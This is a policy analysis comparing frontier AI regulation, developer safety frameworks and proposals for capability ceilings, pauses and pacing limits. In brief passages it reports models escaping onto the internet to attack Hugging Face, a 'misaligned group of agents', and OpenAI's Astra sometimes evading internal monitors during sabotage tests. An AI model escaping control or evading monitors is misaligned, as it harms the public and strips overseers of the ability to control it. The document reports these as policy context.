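California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include the model's intended uses and restrictions, among other things (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal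 use of models.

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The law leaves each company to decide what level of ability creates such a risk and what to do about it. The state can therefore penalize Larch for training past a certain level only if Larch's own framework commits it to stopping there.

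New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature first passed it. Its trigger combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts the original fines at up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced most of the text, including the triggers, with California's and cut the fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's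 own.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three to require outside audits. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The law also sets standards for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois has given the industry two years less. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

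| Law | Trigger for the heaviest tier | Main duties | Start | Penalties | Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Covered |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation | Not covered |
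| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar framework, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation | Not covered |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Similar framework, annual outside audit | Disclosure statement in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | Include $1,000 a day for not filing the disclosure statement | Not covered |

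The Illinois dates and daily penalty come from a compliance table by Carahsoft, a technology distributor. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives January 2028 as the date for the whole law, which is right for its most demanding parts.

Larch therefore has to evaluate its model under EU law but could release the same model in California without telling the state anything. If the model's training compute passed 10^26 operations, the state's maximum fine of $1 million would equal about 15 hours of Larch's revenue.

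### Company policies and the level that was supposed to mean stop

Companies' own policies usually base duties on what a model can do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Once a model has that ability, the company promises to tighten security for the weights and strengthen safeguards against misuse. These policies are closer to a capability ban than the American laws are, and they don't depend on revenue. Larch has no such duties unless it writes its own policy. If it then became a large frontier developer, California could hold it to that policy.

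#### Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy ties particular safeguards to particular abilities. At the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, the company maintains automatic filters, access controls and defences against theft of the weights. At the higher one, for novel weapons, it extends the same protections to more kinds of request, but neither threshold requires a halt.

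Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the older policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The company loosened it several times as its models improved:

- In October 2024, it doubled the longest interval between full evaluations to six months and dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between tested models and the danger level. Anthropic admitted that its methods could not give confident predictions of such a buffer, and that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish it.
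- On 14 May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to cover. Eight days later, it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4.
- On 10 February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the unconditional promise to pause.
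- On 8 July 2026, it specified that the research threshold would not be met if AI help merely offset a slowdown from other causes. METR thought that models dated a week later might already have crossed the threshold.

Each change had a technical or strategic reason. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal the weights and that the main biological danger came from ordinary users getting past the filters. On the pause, Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A post defending the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that the company had presented the policy as unconditional,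 so making it conditional was a massive change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the question as one of trust.

A regulator could hardly rely on a limit that the developer can remove when its models approach it, even though the defenders are right that the policy allowed revision. The rewrite also added some accountability, including regular risk reports and, in certain cases, outside review. The remaining commitments to pause depend on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay if it is well ahead. It also promises to delay if its safeguards are worse than its rivals' and it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. The second promise no longer applies if even one of those rivals cannot show this.

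#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs strong security during development, and if it does so in weapons or hacking, it also needs safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. The 2025 revision dropped two lower levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the revision also let the company adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

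The halt had its first real test after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when outside experts disagreed about whether the model involved had already reached Critical in cybersecurity. One suggested that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that if escaping onto the internet and attacking another company didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

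Then a different model, Astra, approached the same level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra and was pausing work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls. OpenAI had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the attack, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning was still on hold on 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That report also estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring took about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

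OpenAI restarted a large paused run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model broadly on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

OpenAI did slow down, at considerable expense, and it reported large improvements. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor. But the company never stopped all work on Astra, and by the time it formally placed the model at Critical, it had already decided the conditions for ending a halt were met. It also released the model knowing that oversight had become harder in one respect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

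In practice, the Critical level called for stronger safeguards, and the developer decided when they were strong enough. OpenAI's framework allowed this because it never said that a Critical model must not exist. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the timing to models approaching the framework's thresholds. The revision will show whether OpenAI keeps a level that calls for a halt.

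#### Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is based on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked" levels in some fields (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated 2026). These give the company time to prepare before a model reaches a critical level.

The main checkpoint comes at release. According to ConductAtlas' third-party summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company deploys a model broadly. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the revision an improvement overall but criticizes it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

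*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that each of the three companies has "walked back or worked around" its commitments over the past two years. Its case is strongest against Anthropic, which withdrew an explicit promise. Google DeepMind's tracked levels, however, strengthen its commitments.

### Staying under a trigger, or never reaching it

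A developer can easily avoid the American laws by training a model with slightly less computing. Suppose Larch plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cuts it by 10%, to 9.9 × 10^25. If methods improve sixfold a year, about three weeks of progress makes up for the lost computing, and Larch avoids the framework, the incident reports and the audit. Cutting computing this way is less reliable in Europe, because the Commission can designate a model just below its threshold.

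Companies also have some discretion in how they count operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles meant to reduce gaming without discouraging safety work. The two aims can conflict. A developer near the line has a reason to skip training a model to refuse dangerous requests if that training counts toward the total, but exempting it gives the developer a reason to describe other training as safety work.

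Revenue is harder to manipulate, since Larch would have to give up $100 million in sales to get back to $500 million. Splitting the company wouldn't help in California, which also counts affiliates' revenue. But revenue can lag well behind a model's abilities. A start-up with a model over 10^26 operations and revenue of $100 million in 2026 could earn $1 billion in 2027 and not become a large developer until January 2028. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months, it would grow eightfold during 2027.

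Some developers may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 to build superintelligence safely, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. Under the state laws, a company like that could train the largest model in the world and stay in the lighter tier.

Small models are a bigger gap. DeepSeek built R1, its 2025 reasoning model, on a model called V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

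6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the European figure and a thirtieth of the American one, yet R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several math and coding tests. Of the four laws, only the AI Act would let officials put such a model in the top tier.

Companies that modify somebody else's model can also avoid a provider's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a modifier normally counts as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The researchers who greatly improved an open model's performance at mathematics with 26 minutes of training used a tiny fraction of that.

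Fixed thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. The European Commission can change its thresholds by issuing a new legal act, whereas SB 53 only requires an annual reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. In the United States, giving an agency that power takes careful drafting. Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses the end of *Chevron* deference, the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. A legislature that wants officials to be able to lower a compute threshold should therefore explicitly give them that power and state what they may base the new figure on.

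### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose avoiding many of these problems by basing legal duties on the company. A law would cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier, and point out that the United States already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly.

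Much of their argument concerns how hard it is to count training compute. A law would have to say whether lost operations count when a run fails halfway and engineers restart it from a saved copy. It would also have to say when training ends, if it ever does, for a model that keeps learning while customers use it. And if one model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a second model below the threshold, the law would have to say whether the second model is covered because of the first. Legislatures could settle these questions, but different states might settle them differently, and regulators would have to investigate how each model was trained, whereas annual spending is simpler to audit.

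A company trigger also covers activities that don't belong to any one model, such as protecting research secrets or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. It suits AI-driven acceleration too, which auditors can measure only across a whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to help the public and the government understand the risks before anyone can define a dangerous property precisely.

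Whether the law covered Larch would depend on the spending threshold. If the threshold were $1 billion and Larch's investors let it spend twice its revenue, the law would cover the company, including all its unreleased models and experiments. It could also cover Safe Superintelligence, even though that company has nothing to sell. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction by using revenue, but a company still has to train a large model before its revenue matters.

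But a small company, or one that copies a stronger model, can be dangerous without spending much. The Center for Data Innovation favours a definition based on the capabilities that create the risk, which would cover a small developer with a very capable model. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would keep the definition up to date. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone can write such a definition yet, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and a model may acquire them during training, before anyone has tested it.

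Both sides have a point, but the objection is more serious for a ban. A disclosure law can miss a small firm and still work if the large ones produce most of the useful information, so company triggers work well for the lower tiers, where the aim is to find out what the leading developers are doing. The prohibition itself has to apply to everyone, because even one copy of a prohibited model at a firm with ten employees would violate it.

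Another company-based design would have the industry regulate itself under government supervision, as Wall Street brokers do. A 2026 proposal in Lawfare would require every frontier developer to follow the rules of a self-regulatory body, with appeals to a federal agency and then to the courts. The agency would have to supervise the body closely, since critics of self-regulation expect the industry to capture it.

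### No tier in force forbids a system outright

None of the four laws sets a level of ability above which a model is illegal. The AI Act comes closest, because the Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if it finds a serious systemic risk, but it must make that finding for each model separately. The act's newest prohibitions don't depend on how capable a model is. They have been in force since 2 December 2026 and concern systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

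New York nearly went further with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill set no capability threshold, but it would have let the state challenge a release even if the developer had followed its own framework. Negotiators dropped the clause when they replaced most of the bill with California's text.

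The White House Accord, which leading companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary, but the federal government may already be blocking some models informally. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, American developers face a top tier with no published trigger and no defined way to leave it. Larch could spend a year building a model that complies with every written law and not learn of officials' objections until it tried to release the model.

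## Proposals for tiers that end in a prohibition

Several researchers and campaigners have designed schemes whose top tier requires development to stop, which no tier in current laws does. Most of the schemes increase a developer's duties from tier to tier, so officials would already be familiar with a system before they had to forbid it. The designers disagree widely about where regulation should begin. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed treaty proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found starting thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations of training compute, a ten-thousandfold range.

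### Counting autonomy, generality and intelligence

The physicist Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later published the Statement on Superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argued that the most acute risks come from systems that combine three properties: autonomy (acting without close direction), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks very well). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a chatbot can be general and intelligent but unable to do much by itself. Aguirre's scheme assigns a system to a tier based on how many of these properties it has in strong form.

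| Strong properties | Duties before training | Duties before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| One | None | Depend on the risk and the use |
| Two | Register with a national authority | Pass independent audits and show that the risk of major harm is low enough |
| All three | Get a safety and security plan approved | Guarantee bounded risk, human control and a permanent shutdown switch |
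| Above a compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

One cap would limit the computing behind a model's output to 10^27 operations, counting both training and use. A second would limit the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 250,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier for Llama 3.1. Companies would report their totals once they reached 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations a second. A cap on speed is unusual, and it covers computing during use, which American and European thresholds leave out.

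Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would change liability first. A company whose system had all three properties would pay for any harm it caused, however careful the company had been, and a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. Executives could face criminal charges in some cases, and judges could order a halt. A developer that could show one of the properties was missing or manageable would face only ordinary liability, which depends on fault. This gives companies a reason to stay well below the top tier without an official having to say exactly where it begins. But a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, so liability is the weakest deterrent for the worst disasters.

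People could argue over the word "strong" just as they could over "automate" in the US bill. In early 2025, autonomy was the property AI lacked most, but agents have since gained a great deal of it. A model could therefore acquire its third property through a series of updates, with no obvious moment of crossing. The caps are clear, but the first is more than ten times the training compute of most of Anthropic's 2026 models. Aguirre foresaw part of this problem, warning that better algorithms might require a lower cap or make computing largely irrelevant. He would allow more powerful systems only once scientists understood how to build them safely and governments could manage them, and he thinks humanity as a whole should make that decision.

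### Forbidden precursors and licences

In 2024 ControlAI, the nonprofit behind Alex Sobel's bill, published *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and his co-authors. The paper proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years while governments build institutions and researchers develop a science of what AI systems can do. It would forbid superintelligence and several precursors: AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment its operators set for it, and AI whose makers can't give good reasons in advance to expect it to stay within its limits. National regulators would license large training runs, large computing centres and the uses of powerful models.

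Aguirre describes the plan as more centralized than his own. He says it would put all frontier development under a single international body and use categorical prohibitions instead of graduated restrictions. He endorses it too but thinks it would take even more political will. The 20 years are a target for the first stage. After that, the plan would allow more powerful AI to the extent that the new science let people predict and control it.

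The forbidden tier in this proposal starts before superintelligence itself, at the abilities that lead to it, much like the precursor rule in the Sanders and Casar bill. Both have difficulty separating dangerous automation of AI research from routine software. A licence could help, because an official can write conditions for a particular laboratory, such as which experiments its AI agents may launch without approval, while a criminal statute has to use the same words for everyone.

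### A monitored band below a forbidden one

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, bases its tiers on training compute and sets the thresholds very low.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
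| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

DeepSeek's R1, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, would be at four times the upper limit, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B would be at five times. People could keep using models that existed before the agreement, and developers could still build specialized systems, such as those that drive cars.

The treaty would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach the monitored band and about five years to reach the forbidden one:

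10^24 / (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 5 years

That protection would weaken as methods improved. The treaty's drafters assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After five years, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take only about 4 × 10^21, below even the monitored band. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. The draft therefore forbids research that advances general AI, though its drafters concede that such a restriction is "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers.

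An executive council led by the United States and China could change the thresholds. Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a record of success over several years and broadly agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Governments would also want controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to build the new systems. Meeting these conditions could take decades. The agreement would take effect in stages, starting with transparency measures between governments.

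The draft calls for stopping early, both because abilities are hard to predict and because controls become more intrusive once a dangerous ability exists. If a model can already largely automate AI research, regulators have to control how people run it as well as what they train. The 2025 draft concentrates on training, but after METR's findings about Anthropic, a version signed today would probably need controls on running models too.

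### A pause that depends on audits

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty without a fixed ceiling. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold and could revise it or add other measures. Public auditors with deep access would test models above the threshold several times during development. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes decided that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the country responsible would have to pause its development.

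The developer would have to convince the institutes that the risk was acceptable, so an inconclusive test would count against it. The pause would have no fixed length, and the developer could presumably resume after convincing them. There would be no exemption for an international laboratory, although other plans in the review include one. Tolga Bilge's proposed treaty, for example, would reserve models above 10^23 operations for a joint laboratory and forbid everyone, including the laboratory, to go above 2.5 × 10^25, a limit that Llama 3.1 passed in 2024.

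A conditional pause would block very little useful AI if the tests worked well. However, the UK's institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that this is still an open problem. Secrecy may also mean that institutes can examine only models built in their own countries, in which case American officials would have to accept a Chinese institute's word that a Chinese model had passed, and vice versa. Two governments that distrust each other would find it easier to check a limit on computing.

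### One model under two designs

Suppose the hypothetical developer Larch starts a new general-purpose model after one of these schemes has taken effect, and the model passes through three stages. The table shows how differently Aguirre's tiers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would work in this case.

| Stage | What the model can do | Aguirre's tiers | The institute's draft |
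|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^23 operations | Answers questions on most subjects, often badly | General only: no duties before training | Approved and monitored |
| 6 × 10^25 operations | Answers like an expert but needs close supervision | General and intelligent: registration, reports on computing, audits before release | Prohibited |
| 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning | Runs research projects alone for weeks | All three properties: approved safety plan, guarantees, strict liability | Prohibited |

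The designs diverge at 10^24 operations. Under the institute's draft, Larch would have to stop there and could never build the expert assistant it hoped to sell. Under Aguirre's, it could build a system that conducts AI research without supervision and still use only a tenth of the compute cap. The safeguard at that stage would be officials' approval of Larch's plans, so much would depend on how strict the officials were.

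Part of this result reverses as training methods improve. If they improve sixfold a year, three years later the last stage would take only 4.6 × 10^23 operations, which is inside the institute's monitored band. Only the research ban and the rule about approved methods would then prevent that stage. Aguirre's tiers would treat the model as before, because the model's three properties don't depend on how much computation Larch used to train it.

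### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei shares many of these fears but doesn't want a prohibition on further progress. In his September essay, he argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would try. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He proposed outside evaluators at every company, then limits agreed among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments such as China's.

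He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He argued that an extra year or two spent studying current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the plan became an outline for legislation with five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they started training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
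2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access that employees have.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.
5. An agency would block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

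The last principle replaces the cap on computing for capabilities research that Amodei had suggested in September. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an investor's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), Amodei now prefers ability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They would amount to a prohibition that lapses when the safeguards are good enough, similar to the conditional treaty but enforced by one country's regulator.

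Amodei calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* opposes his view but gives his first point some support, since it estimates that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The paper concludes that the world needs a treaty, whereas Amodei concludes that America should slow down while keeping its lead. The deeper disagreement is about whether companies can build it safely. The paper argues that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that careful management can't make up for that.

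### How the speed limit would work

The waiting period in the fourth principle would start at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each new model helps to build the next one, so delaying a model's use slows the development of later models.

The length of the delay depends on how much better the new model is. Suppose it would make research s times as fast as the old one. During a wait of W days, the company continues with the old model and completes work that the new one would have done in W / s days. It therefore loses:

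W × (1 − 1 / s) days

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days |

The rule is a small burden while models improve gradually and a larger one when a model makes a big jump, which is sensible for a safety measure. But it can't delay any single generation by more than the waiting period.

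Simulations that include the feedback between generations also predict modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both used models from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, so the second estimate only weakly confirms the first. Still, the 126-day estimate would have to be far too low for the delay to reach the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. His legislation has other parts, however, and the agency could extend the wait.

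Anthropic is voluntarily trying a version in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, partly to work on security, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei describing a six-week delay as "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland calculates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

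A legal speed limit would also have to deal with capability creep. As proposed, it covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Suppose a company updates its model every two weeks and each update makes research 3% faster. No single update is significant, but after 26 of them research is more than twice as fast:

1.03^26 ≈ 2.2

Lifland's estimate assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption he calls generous. A simple way to keep small updates from adding up without a wait would be to compare each one with the last model that completed its wait instead of with the previous update. The purpose of the research is harder to police, because a study of how networks learn can count as safety research and still help a company train a better next model.

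### The critics of pacing

Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure competitors to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company at the front of that race also draws its rivals towards superintelligence. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate and that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that careful operation can make the risks very small. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should leave states free to be stricter and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. The liability Amodei has in mind depends on fault, so it is much milder than Aguirre's.

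In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that a company in the lead should not design its own regulation, especially when every proposal benefits it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf notes that the government requires those supervisors and backs them with large fines. He also argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineers at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the one between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

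The second essay answers part of Karpf's September criticism by calling for mandatory evaluators and a government that can block training. It doesn't solve the problem of pay, and Anthropic still had a large part in choosing which rules the public is discussing. METR's work at Anthropic is mixed evidence, since METR publicly criticized the company's risk report but was there by invitation and couldn't publish much of what it learned.

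People who want a stop think the numbers are far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) multiplies 14 days by six generations of models, which he considers an optimistic estimate of how many will come before control is lost, and gets 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance of delaying that outcome, whatever its rivals do.

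Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China kept racing, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing. He thinks this is necessary because making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He still supports Amodei's first three principles and would like a longer version of the fourth. He objects to the fifth because safety tests are too immature to set the pace, so for now he would cap computing for research instead.

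### Margins, powers and losses

The designs can be compared by where their forbidden tier begins, who can move it, and how much useful AI people would give up.

| Design | Forbidden tier | Who can move it | Useful AI lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^27 operations in total, or 10^20 a second | Governments, with international agreement to raise it | Autonomous general experts, unless their makers can guarantee safety |
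| *A Narrow Path* | Precursors, such as AI that improves AI | Governments and a new international body | Research agents and powerful general models without a licence |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | New training above 10^24 operations | A council led by the US and China | Most new general models, possibly for decades |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Any model that auditors find unacceptably risky | AI safety institutes | Models that fail, or can't prove they pass |
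| Amodei | Ability thresholds without matching safeguards | A regulator | Mainly time |

If a prohibited system would take 10^27 operations today, Aguirre's cap has no safety margin, and protection has to come from his lower tiers. The institute's limit is a thousand times lower. Without a research ban, that margin would last nearly four years if methods improved sixfold a year, and a little over six years if they improved threefold. The conditional treaty and Amodei's fifth principle have no stated margin. Their margins would depend on how early the auditors objected, and the record of company thresholds suggests that people near a threshold tend to find reasons why they haven't reached it.

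Some earlier proposals would have governments review a compute threshold once a year, while Scholefield and colleagues cite a recommendation to do it every couple of months. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, it falls by about a quarter in two months, so annual reviews would always come too late. A council of two powerful governments could lower the threshold quickly, but it could raise it just as quickly when both wanted better models. Technical institutes might resist that pressure for longer, though most of them answer to the same governments.

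The losses are hardest to compare, because nobody knows which benefits need more general AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If those cures require models far beyond today's, a halt of several decades could lead to a great many preventable deaths. Aguirre expects most of the medical gains to come from controllable tools that lack at least one of his three properties. A biologist who uses a powerful specialized model might lose little under any of these schemes, but the strictest would rule out nearly everything for somebody who wanted an autonomous general scientist.

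### A fixed ceiling or a limit on the rate

A ceiling forbids abilities above a certain level for as long as it lasts, while a rate limit lets ability keep rising, but more slowly. The choice between them depends on how well anyone knows where the danger begins. For example, if a hypothetical ability index were rising by 20 points a year, legislators could limit the rise to 10 points a year or set a ceiling 15 points above the present level.

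| Where the danger begins | No limit | Half the pace | Ceiling at 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points above today | 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
| 20 points above today | 1 year | 2 years | Not reached while the ceiling holds |
| 40 points above today | 2 years | 4 years | Not reached while the ceiling holds |

In the first row, the ceiling is too high to stop developers before they reach the dangerous level. In the last row, it prevents 25 points of harmless progress. The rate limit delays developers wherever the danger begins, but they eventually reach the dangerous level. Supporters of a rate limit are therefore counting on researchers to use the extra time to make that level safe. Supporters of a ceiling expect this work to take longer than any realistic slowdown would allow, and they accept the lost progress because they would rather set the limit too low than too high.

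Amodei's point about studying current models can support either side. If researchers can learn so much from today's systems, that is a reason to stop here and study them, as well as a reason to have built them. The argument for continuing is stronger if the important failures appear only in more capable systems, but then researchers would first encounter those failures at levels of capability where a mistake could be irreversible.

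Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks a pause would be a blunder, because developers would later resume from a worse position. A ceiling also stores up an overhang of unused methods. But he complains that nobody has worked out what pacing means in practice. One detailed answer comes from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, who would have auditors verify how each company divides its computing and then cap the share for capabilities research. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing on that research. With the exponent that Tadepalli assumed for research compute, cutting the share to 15% would slow progress to about half:

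(15 / 64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway phase of AI-driven progress, by about a year. The waiting period produces a far shorter delay in the simulations. They still consider the cap insufficient and would use the year to negotiate something more durable. The cap is comparatively easy to audit, but it would have to tighten to hold the same pace because computing steadily becomes more productive.

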